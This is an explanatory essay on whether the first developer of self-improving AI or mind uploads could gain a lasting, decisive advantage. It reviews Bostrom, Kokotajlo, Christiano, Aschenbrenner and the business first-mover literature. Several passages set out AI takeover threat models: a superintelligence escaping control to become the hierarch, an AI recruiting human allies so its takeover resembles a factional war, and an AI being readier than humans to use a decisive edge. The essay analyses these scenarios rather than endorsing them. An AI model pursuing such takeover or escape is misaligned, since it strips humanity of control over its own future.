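# Does the first self-improving AI or uploaded mind bring a lasting advantage?

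## What a decisive first-mover advantage would be

A first-mover advantage is what an actor gains by doing something before its rivals. The term has a larger meaning in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence than in business. Some writers hold that whoever first builds a self-improving AI, or first copies a human mind into a computer, will get so far ahead that no rival can catch up, and may end up ruling everyone else. Others expect such a lead to shrink, as earlier technological leads did, or to last only under particular conditions.

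The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor better than itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing this idea in a 2005 essay and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

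### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

A first mover would have what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages were "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes from his book. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may need to be safe from any attack that others can mount now or later. By that standard, a state that could wreck every rival but could be wrecked in return would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

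The holder of a decisive advantage might use it to build a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. Bostrom also lists a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. A singleton may be good or bad, but a bad one is worse than a bad state because it has no better-run neighbour to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

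Either a singleton or a decisive strategic advantage can exist without the other. Countries might form a singleton by slow agreement, with no first mover, and an actor might hold a decisive strategic advantage but decline to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, gives the example of the first years of the Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. The post concludes that the definition should include the will to use the advantage, and proposes testing whether the actor could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development. This test is useful because it replaces "world domination" with something one can picture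 a government attempting. But an election or coup can change an actor's will without changing its capacity, so there is a good case for keeping Bostrom's separation and asking about the two in turn.

### Being ahead, staying ahead, dominating

"The first mover wins" combines three claims: that somebody will be ahead for a while, that the lead will persist, and that it will let its holder dominate permanently.

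Somebody will be ahead almost by definition. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that the leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The claim that a lead will last is much stronger, but even a lasting lead does not amount to domination. Forethought gives the example of the US economy, which is about eight times the size of the British one and would remain so forever if both kept growing at the same exponential rate, but this would not mean that the US governs Britain.

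Writers on AI often go straight from the claim that someone will be briefly ahead to the claim that they will win. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness*, his widely read 2024 essay series, that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this line alongside similar statements. It also includes a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that an actor could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. In this version, the leader has to use the lead to make it last. Bostrom described how this could happen in 2005, writing that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on.

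The first mover could gain lasting dominance in at least two ways. It could keep its lead without acting against rivals, which fails if they catch up. Or it could use a short lead to shut rivals down, which fails if they can hold out or hit back during the few months that matter. The advantage could also be partial. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether states would agree to a moratorium, treats the winner's advantage as a number between 0 (being first brings nothing) and 1 (the winner takes all). That number depends, among other things, on how hostile the parties are, how much the technology spills over and how fast a technical win becomes a military one.

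### Who could hold the lead

Bostrom's essay mentions a state, an elite group or a single individual as possible holders of the advantage. Forethought adds a trading bloc of allied countries, a small group that has staged a coup, and a single company. It thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds the idea "strikingly plausible". What counts as decisive depends on the holder. In pimpale's example, a bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity might suit a terrorist group whose members were immune, but no democracy would consider it.

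The people who build a system may not be the people who control it. A project might employ thousands and answer to one person, or a government might take it over when it starts to look important. Possibly no one would control the whole system. Grace observes that copies of one AI system could together outdo the combined efforts of the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different customers would control different copies. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies.

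To gain a decisive advantage, the first mover has to keep control of the AI it builds. If a superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI) slipped out of human control, Rendall and colleagues write, "it might itself become the hierarch", the party at the top of the new order. Its makers would gain nothing from having built it first, because the advantage belongs to whoever can direct the system. They would also face one more rival, probably the strongest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes in its payoffs that an uncontrolled superintelligence harms the developer and the rival alike, and that this harm can exceed the entire benefit of a safe win.

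### The self-improvement loop

Most technologies do little to speed up their own development. A better jet engine does not design the next jet engine. AI might, and this is the main reason for thinking that a lead in AI could behave unlike earlier leads. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop that, in its simplest form, runs like this:

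1. Human researchers and the current AI system look for better algorithms, meaning methods that reach a given level of capability with less computation.
2. The developer trains a new model with the better algorithms. On the same chips, the new model comes out more capable than the old one.
3. The new model joins the research. It finds further improvements faster than its predecessor did, and the loop starts again.

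The savings in the first step can be large even when people do most of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

An AI can carry out more or less of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a scale from Anthropic that starts with humans writing all the code, as they did before 2023, moves through coding assistants and agents that delegate to other agents, and ends with agents that design and train their own successors. The survey also warns that people use "self-improvement" for much more modest things, such as a model revising its own draft answer.

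The loop's effect on a race depends on how long each circuit takes and how much it adds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that results. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for a full circuit the generation time. The amount each circuit adds depends on two opposing effects: better AI speeds up research, but discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for which effect prevails. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. If the rate at which new improvements arrive then rises by less than 1 per cent, growth gradually fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, progress accelerates.

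That last case, in which each gain makes the next come faster, is an intelligence explosion in the usual sense. Economists sometimes reserve the term for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, whatever the pattern of its progress. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively judge that the loop is strengthening but does not yet sustain itself. Some parts of the loop may never go much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, for example, that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit.

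### Making an emulation

The other supposed route to a runaway lead is to emulate a human brain. An emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the three-step version that many people expect to become feasible first.

To upload a mind, technicians first freeze the brain and scan it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components lie and how they connect. This process destroys the original brain. Next, they turn the scan into a model, which must accurately simulate how neurons behave over time as well as how they connect. Then they run the model on a computer, with artificial senses and limbs or inside a virtual environment. If a computer can reproduce how the brain's components work, the result should behave as the person did.

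Chalmers also considers replacing neurons one at a time in a living brain, and scanning a brain without harming it, for which he saw no technology on the horizon. Most of his essay is about whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Those questions matter far more to someone considering the procedure than they do in a contest for power, which depends on what the emulation can do.

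### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose AI capability doubles every 4 months and the follower is 6 months behind. The leader is then one and a half doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the follower's. The ratio will still be 2.8 next year because both sides are doubling at the same pace.

A factor of 2.8 is hard to picture for "capability", which has no agreed unit, but easier to picture for efficiency. In the models that Ord reviews, AI labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, so a leader 2.8 times as efficient gets 2.8 times as much AI labour from the same chips. That is a large advantage, but a follower with three times the chips would cancel it.

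The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's depends on the lead time divided by the doubling time. A 12-month lead gives a ratio of 8 if capability doubles every four months, while a 6-month lead gives a ratio of 64 if it doubles every month. Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff favours a single winner depends on this relation.

If growth itself accelerates, the ratio no longer stays put. Forethought uses a simple formula for the case, there applied to national economies:

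Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting level, t is time, and k sets the strength of the feedback. On this curve the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, so whoever is bigger also grows faster. Give the leader a starting level of 1.0 and the follower 0.8:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5/k | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9/k | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
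| 0.99/k | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

For half the run hardly anything seems to happen, and then the follower's level becomes very small relative to the leader's. The follower still remains exactly 0.25/k behind in time throughout. If that gap is 6 months, the leader reaches ten times its starting level after 21.6 months and the follower reaches that level after 27.6. A leader who wants to make a 26-fold lead permanent has those 6 months to do it.

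The curve is an idealisation because it puts the leader at infinity at t = 1/k. No real quantity reaches infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. The formula can at best describe part of the path before some limit takes over, perhaps a ceiling on capability or a generation time that stops shrinking. Ord shows that if the generation time is fixed, the curve cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain from each circuit.

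The relative lead can also widen when capability never becomes infinite. In one of Ord's alternatives, capability A grows at the rate A log A, so it eventually outpaces any exponential but stays finite at every date. If two parties start on that curve at levels 10 and 8, the ratio between them climbs from 1.25 to more than 9 by the time the leader's proportional growth rate is ten times its starting value.

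A ceiling on discovery would narrow the gap, because the follower would keep advancing after the leader had nothing left to discover. Contact between the two sides could narrow it much earlier, but the formulas assume that nothing passes from leader to follower. Forethought drew the diverging curves but finds one objection to them fairly convincing: laggards can copy what the leader worked hard to discover.

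## The case that the first to self-improve stays ahead

Arguments that the first to self-improve will stay ahead rely on either speed or secrecy. If self-improvement is fast enough, the race ends before anyone has time to copy the leader. Good, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky relied mostly on this argument. Even if self-improvement is slower, the leader may hide enough of its work that copying never closes the gap. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued this, and later found a serious mistake in his argument.

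### The runaway machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

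The missed date doesn't weaken the argument that an ultraintelligent machine would leave people behind. But rivals may have such machines too, and the argument doesn't show that a second one, switched on six months later by somebody else, would also fall behind.

Yudkowsky tried to supply that reason in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that when people improve technology, the brains doing the research stay the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code also improves the researcher, so each gain helps it find the next. He expected this loop either to stall quickly or to accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. If it accelerated, the first project's AI might improve so much within weeks or hours that other projects would have no time to respond.

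Self-improvement can produce a lot of growth before it peters out, even if that growth never becomes explosive. Under the condition that Cunningham and colleagues give, a loop in which each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.95 per cent would eventually peter out. But efficiency would rise a thousandfold before its growth rate fell by even 30 per cent.

According to Grace, Hanson saw his dispute with Yudkowsky as one about "architectural" innovations, meaning single design choices with very large effects. In nine years of working in AI, he had never seen one make a huge difference compared with the other reasonable options. In his experience, getting a lot of details right mattered much more. If he is right, Yudkowsky's argument requires one project to find a long series of small improvements by itself, faster than everyone else can find or copy them.

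### Lead time against takeoff time

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* approaches the question by comparing how long the follower lags behind the leader with how long the takeoff lasts. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries.

Suppose the follower starts six months after the leader, a lag within the range of Bostrom's historical examples. If a takeoff lasts three days, the leader finishes almost six months before the follower starts. If it lasts 30 years, the leader still has 29 and a half years to go when the follower starts. Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would go through a slow one at the same time, and that either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff.

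But two projects can be in takeoff at once and still end up far apart, because the pace may change along the way. Bostrom models it like this:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from outside the system. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. He compares two competing projects to cyclists climbing a hill one behind the other. The gap between them widens when the first passes the top and starts downhill.

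In Bostrom's worked example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three months to reach strong superintelligence, far beyond the abilities of present-day civilisation. The leader has a six-month head start, so it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. He thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable the competing projects.

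The outcome in this example depends much more on the three months after the crossover than on the nine months before it. If the first stage had taken nine years, the leader would still have finished three months before the follower crossed over. With a head start of only two months, the follower would cross over in month 11 and would already be accelerating when the leader finished. So Bostrom's leader can win even after a long, gradual first stage, as long as its head start is longer than the second stage.

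Bostrom argues that a follower may not be able to copy the leader in time, because even a rival that watches the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach. In the discussion under Grace's summary of the chapter, a reader, Larks, objected that anyone with access to the leader's code could just run it. Daniel Filan answered that the code might suit different hardware, and that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Neither obstacle seems likely to delay a project with similar chips and a stolen copy by many months. Grace also noted that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving quickly too. Many other projects would then be near the crossover when the leader reached it.

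Bostrom also expects an AI to be more willing than people to use a decisive advantage. Governments rarely risk everything for a chance to expand, and the United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Conspirators also have to fear each other. In a group of 100, 60 might seize power from the other 40, but 35 of the 60 could then shut out the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could shut out the other 15. Anyone in the original 100 may therefore prefer to keep the existing rules. An AI with one set of goals does not have this problem, though an AI that takes orders from a committee still does.

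### Kokotajlo's gradual version

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that even without the sudden explosion, there is a chance of 30 per cent or more that one project or one AI will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chooses to. For the sake of argument, he accepts the view, held by many people, that the explosion is implausible and that AI will instead spread through many competing projects. He starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

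Kokotajlo's first step is to imagine giving countries, including countries from different dates, Elo ratings for war like those of chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples is Germany in 1939 against the whole world of 1910. He also says that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 so obsolete by 1860 that one new ship could defeat a whole fleet of the old kind.

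He thinks a great power with a 30-year lead over its contemporaries could therefore have conquered them. No power ever had such a lead. A few states always stayed near the front and held each other in check.

The second step is to divide 30 years by the speedup. If history runs ten times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 did before. If it runs a hundred times faster, less than four months is enough. A 30-year lead seems absurd, but technology projects do sometimes lead by a year or so.

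The military comparison slightly overstates the later side's advantage. The earlier world produced far less of the fuel that Germany's 1939 tanks ran on, and an army with superior weapons still has to occupy and govern the places it defeats. A bigger problem is that Kokotajlo takes his 30-year figure from great powers, which already had a sizeable share of the world's people and industry. He applies it to AI projects, but most of them lack that share, and a company would not have an army even if it were 30 years ahead of everyone else.

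Kokotajlo does not think it would need one. In the comments under Grace's post, a reader called JoshuaFox brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Other readers replied that the Spaniards had help from disease and local rebels. Years later, Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions that somehow ended with the AI in charge. That is a fair reply about the method, but it makes the 30-year figure less useful, because if alliances and luck can help that much, the required technological lead could be almost any size.

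### Hoarding innovations

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show that a project could get far ahead of the whole world without inventing more than everyone else combined. In the model, many projects produce innovations, and each decides whether to publish or hoard them. A project can use everything public plus whatever it has hoarded, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most innovations to use, even if all the others together discover far more.

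Put some numbers in. The leader makes 12 innovations a year and the runner-up 10, both in secret, while the rest of the world publishes 100. Starting from nothing, the two projects can use:

| After | Leader | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 112 | 110 | 2 |
| 3 years | 336 | 330 | 6 |
| 10 years | 1,120 | 1,100 | 20 |

As Kokotajlo says, the leader stays ahead while making only a tenth of the world's discoveries, and the gap grows every year. But the gap stays under 2 per cent throughout. The runner-up gains 110 innovations a year, so after three years it is about 20 days behind. At that rate the leader would need more than 16 years to build a lead of 0.3 years, the smallest that Kokotajlo thinks decisive.

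He knows that the model omits the intelligence explosion. Innovations should also speed up innovation, and he expects this to widen the gap very quickly, but how quickly depends on the strength of the effect. Suppose both projects start with 100 shared innovations, and each year the leader adds 12 per cent of its stock and the runner-up 10 per cent, on top of the 100 from outside. In the first year they make 12 and 10 of their own, as before. After three years they have 478 and 464, a gap of 3 per cent. After ten years they have about 2,066 and 1,853, a gap of 11 per cent.

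In this example, feedback widens the relative gap, but slowly, and only because the leader gets more out of each innovation than the runner-up does. If both add 10 per cent a year and the leader's only edge is starting with 120 innovations instead of 100, its advantage falls from 20 per cent to under 3 per cent in ten years, because the published work far outweighs the head start. For hoarding to produce anything like world domination, the feedback has to be much stronger, or the leader's private share of progress much larger.

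### Leaks, budgets and coalitions

Hoarding discoveries helps a project only if they stay secret. Kokotajlo expects research to go 10 to 100 times faster without a matching rise in leaks and successful spying, because people will still work in companies and governments much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but it was trying to seal off an entire economy for decades, while an AI project only has to seal off itself for a few years or months.

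Automation could make secrets easier to keep, since a laboratory where AI does most of the research has fewer people who can leak, defect or take a job with a rival. But the remaining secrets may be easier to steal in bulk, because a spy who copies a trained model gets a copy of much of the laboratory's research staff. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo reports that security experts at the major AI companies tell him the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated those companies already.

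A project that hoards its technology also gives up sales revenue. Kokotajlo points out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit by 2019 and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thinks a leader could survive without sales for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. This is plausible when the rest of the economy is growing by a few per cent a year. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, rivals that sold their products would have far more to reinvest, and an investor who waited for returns would quickly fall behind. A leader might get round this by selling access to its model while keeping its methods secret, which would bring in money and give less away to rivals.

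The rest of the world could also form a coalition that pools its discoveries and excludes the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress comes from rare, smart individuals who talk face to face. That was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. Aschenbrenner, who largely shares his conclusion, attributes at least half of AI progress to algorithms, but that still leaves a large part that depends on chips and power stations, which take whole industries to build. Kokotajlo adds that a successful coalition is itself just another project, so one project could still end up with a decisive advantage, though it would no longer be the one that was first.

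In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. The leader is a year ahead of the next project, but spying, sales and leaks then cut the lead to six months. He writes that six months by then equal 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. But his own assumption that progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than that pace gives 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his 30-year standard only if progress runs at least 60 times faster.

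### Kokotajlo's correction

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo noticed a deeper problem, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of hoarded ideas the follower lacks, and the other is the time the follower would need to acquire as many ideas as the leader has now.

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its advantage in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road, where the distance between them grows but one remains three seconds behind the other. If the leader instead finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public work, that public work acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows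 slightly, but its advantage in time shrinks dramatically.

A follower that gains 12 ideas a year and lacks 36 that the leader has is three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 120 ideas a year, and those 36 ideas put it only 0.3 years behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 360 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old pace. When progress is faster, a shorter lead is enough to be decisive, but the leader has to keep just as many ideas secret to get it.

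Kokotajlo recommended that the website LessWrong leave the post out of its collection of the best writing of 2019. A reader thought the core claim had survived, but he replied that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", namely that the more widely progress is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo still defends part of the argument. He thinks that the necessary lead gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. A leader can also lengthen its lead. It attracts talent and investment, may collect more data as more people use its products, and can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Another reader suggested that leaks and spying would accelerate less than the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this "probably" made a decisive advantage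 more likely than in past accelerations, but he was not sure that it would outweigh the shrinking of the lead.

He also guesses, without offering a calculation, that a single company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. The hoarding model was supposed to work for a project with only a small share of the world's research, but after the correction the leader needs a large share.

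### A lead between states

States are better placed than companies to gain a lasting advantage, since they can tax, conscript and fight. In his review, Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power might pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Christiano disagreed about smaller actors.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the first state with self-improving AI would stay ahead, using the Gulf War of 1991 as his model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but technology 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000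 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, through the work of billions of automated scientists and engineers. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead was in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks it could even allow a surprise attack on a rival's nuclear forces. Faster economic growth would add to the advantage once robots could do physical work, and he suggests a rate of tens of per cent a year. If one of two equal economies grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade.

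At ten times the normal pace, three years bring 30 years' worth of progress, and the comparison with Iraq holds up. One year brings only ten, and a few months much less. To argue that a few months could be decisive, Aschenbrenner therefore relies on something closer to Bostrom's final sprint, a rapid intelligence explosion in which a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might shut down a rival's military by hacking it, before anyone had built a new weapon. His claim about months thus requires an intelligence explosion in addition to the fast science and fast factories behind his claim about years.

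The Gulf War is also a narrow precedent. The coalition set out to push one army, which had no nuclear weapons, out of Kuwait, and it did not try to govern Iraq, let alone the world.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree about secrecy. Kokotajlo's argument depends on leaks staying rare. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories had such poor security that China could easily infiltrate them. He expected Western algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger within a few years, but he thought someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. Unless security improved greatly, he expected China to steal the key algorithms and match the United States, or to steal a finished automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If China then took fewer precautions than the United States, it could reach superintelligence first.

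## The case that rivals catch up

A follower can catch up without stealing anything by buying the leader's products, reading published research, hiring the leader's former staff, or waiting to see which approach works and then adopting it. People who expect leads in AI to shrink argue that these methods will remain available because companies will develop and sell AI much as they have other products.

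### Many small innovations

Hanson took this position in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that economies grow through a huge number of small innovations, which people mostly make while dealing with particular practical problems. Each firm or country makes only a fraction of these innovations and gets the rest through trade and imitation, so a region that pulls ahead tends to pull its trading partners along. Hanson expected AI to speed up growth across the world economy, perhaps as dramatically as farming and industry once did, without any single project outgrowing the rest.

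In later essays, Hanson also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that a project could increase. He regards it as a loose name for many skills and pieces of knowledge. A machine that got better at writing code would still have to learn how to run a mine or bargain with a supplier, and the people who already have those skills work elsewhere.

Suppose a project makes 1 per cent of the world's improvements in AI and gets the other 99 per cent from outside. If outsiders stopped sharing, the project would have to become a hundred times as productive to keep its old pace. Kokotajlo doubts that outsiders could organise such an embargo. But if they keep sharing, the project's rivals can also use most of the improvements it relies on.

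The best reply to Hanson is that AI may change how much one organisation can do alone. His picture fits a world where inventive people are scarce and spread over thousands of firms. A project that can copy its AI researchers could set a million of them to work on a million small problems, giving one company the division of labour of a whole economy. Progress would still consist of small innovations, but one project would make most of them. However, the project would need enough chips to run all the copies, and it would have to find out about the small problems, many of which turn up only in workplaces such as mines and warehouses.

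### Slightly worse systems come first

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in this dispute. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI will already transform the world, making economies grow almost as fast and armies almost as powerful as the better one would. Whoever builds the incredibly intelligent AI will therefore face rivals who already have something nearly as good.

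Christiano turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. World growth is still far below that, so the forecast remains untested. Christiano was not certain of it, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

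Christiano also thought that a company that kept its discoveries to itself, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, would fall behind competitors that sold theirs and reinvested the money. He added that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, so he would call it a coalition of states rather than a project.

The usual counterexample to the "slightly worse" argument is the human brain. A chimpanzee's brain looks only somewhat worse than ours, but chimpanzees have no cities. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers try to make each version as useful as they can. This seems right, but a small difference in what an AI can do may still make a large difference to the speed of research. If AI does 90 per cent of the work and people do the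 rest at their usual pace, research goes at most ten times faster. At 99 per cent the limit is a hundred times, and at 100 per cent people no longer hold the work back. Christiano could fairly respond that the tenfold and hundredfold speedups would come first and give everyone some warning.

The bigger difficulty is that a smooth takeoff can still leave the follower far behind. With a six-month lead, the leader is only 9 per cent ahead if capability doubles every four years and 41 per cent ahead if it doubles every year, but if it doubles every month, the gap is again 64-fold. Christiano gives a good reason to expect strong rivals at the start of a takeoff, but this doesn't show that they will still be close at the end.

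### Technologies that nobody won

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander writes that Thomas Edison perhaps won the "race" for electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla are now just as important as the companies they founded. Charles Babbage, Alan Turing and Steve Jobs all have some claim to have won the computer race, but the centre of chip manufacturing is in Taiwan.

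Alexander thinks the technology races that mattered most were over military technologies in wartime, above all nuclear weapons. He thinks nuclear weapons were unusual because a country either has them or does not, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. By contrast, when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse and slightly less stealthy.

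Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber. A country two years behind still has AI, though it is worse. The exception would be a hard takeoff, in which an AI that crosses a certain threshold keeps improving itself without limit, and whoever gets there second has lost. He is sceptical of this scenario because computing power often limits AI development. He also thinks the winner would probably lose control of the AI, because they would have had no chance to correct it between one level of ability and the next. He complains that many people contradict themselves by dismissing the dangers of AI on the grounds that it is just another technology, while refusing to slow down because of a race that an ordinary technology would not create.

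Alexander's examples understate a little how much an early lead can matter. Having electricity is almost part of the definition of a developed country, and hundreds of millions of people elsewhere still lack it. Edison's family did not rule the world, but the countries that industrialised early ruled much of Asia and Africa, in some places for generations. The prospect of eventually getting the technology may have been little comfort to the people they ruled.

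He also seems too strict in requiring a threshold for a real race. Forethought's curve of accelerating growth has no threshold, yet a follower that starts at 80 per cent of the leader's level ends up with less than a twentieth of the leader's capability. A race therefore needs strong feedback, with or without a threshold. A threshold also isn't enough for lasting dominance, as the short American nuclear monopoly shows.

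### What happened to commercial pioneers

Business researchers have studied for decades whether companies benefit from being first. *First Movers Advantages*, by Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), shaped much of this work. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip*, they thought a pioneer might benefit by keeping ahead in technology, tying up scarce resources such as good sites and distribution channels, or winning customers who then stay loyal.

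Montgomery and Lieberman also described four advantages of coming later:

- A follower can free-ride on what the pioneer spent.
- It can wait until it is clearer which technology works and what customers want.
- It can enter with a new technology that makes the pioneer's obsolete.
- It can exploit the pioneer's inertia, since established firms often struggle to adapt.

AI has versions of most of these. A leader could buy up chips and electricity, and a follower could avoid methods that the leader wasted money on. Which side benefits more probably varies by industry. Patents protect inventions well in some industries and poorly in others, and a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is fast, because rivals have more chances to overtake the leader.

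Early statistical studies found that market pioneers held about 30 per cent of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these studies overstated the pioneers' success. The main databases left out failed firms and relied on firms to say whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52 per cent of firms said they had.

Golder and Tellis instead went through old periodicals and books to find the first firm to sell in each of 50 product categories. They had enough information on 36 categories to measure how the pioneers had done. They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

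| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The 10 per cent average counts failed pioneers as having no market share, and surviving pioneers averaged 19 per cent. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but only five years after them in categories that began after the Second World War. The typical pioneer in those newer categories led for five years. For instance, Remington Rand sold its first Univac computer in 1951, IBM entered the market in 1953, and IBM dominated it by 1955.

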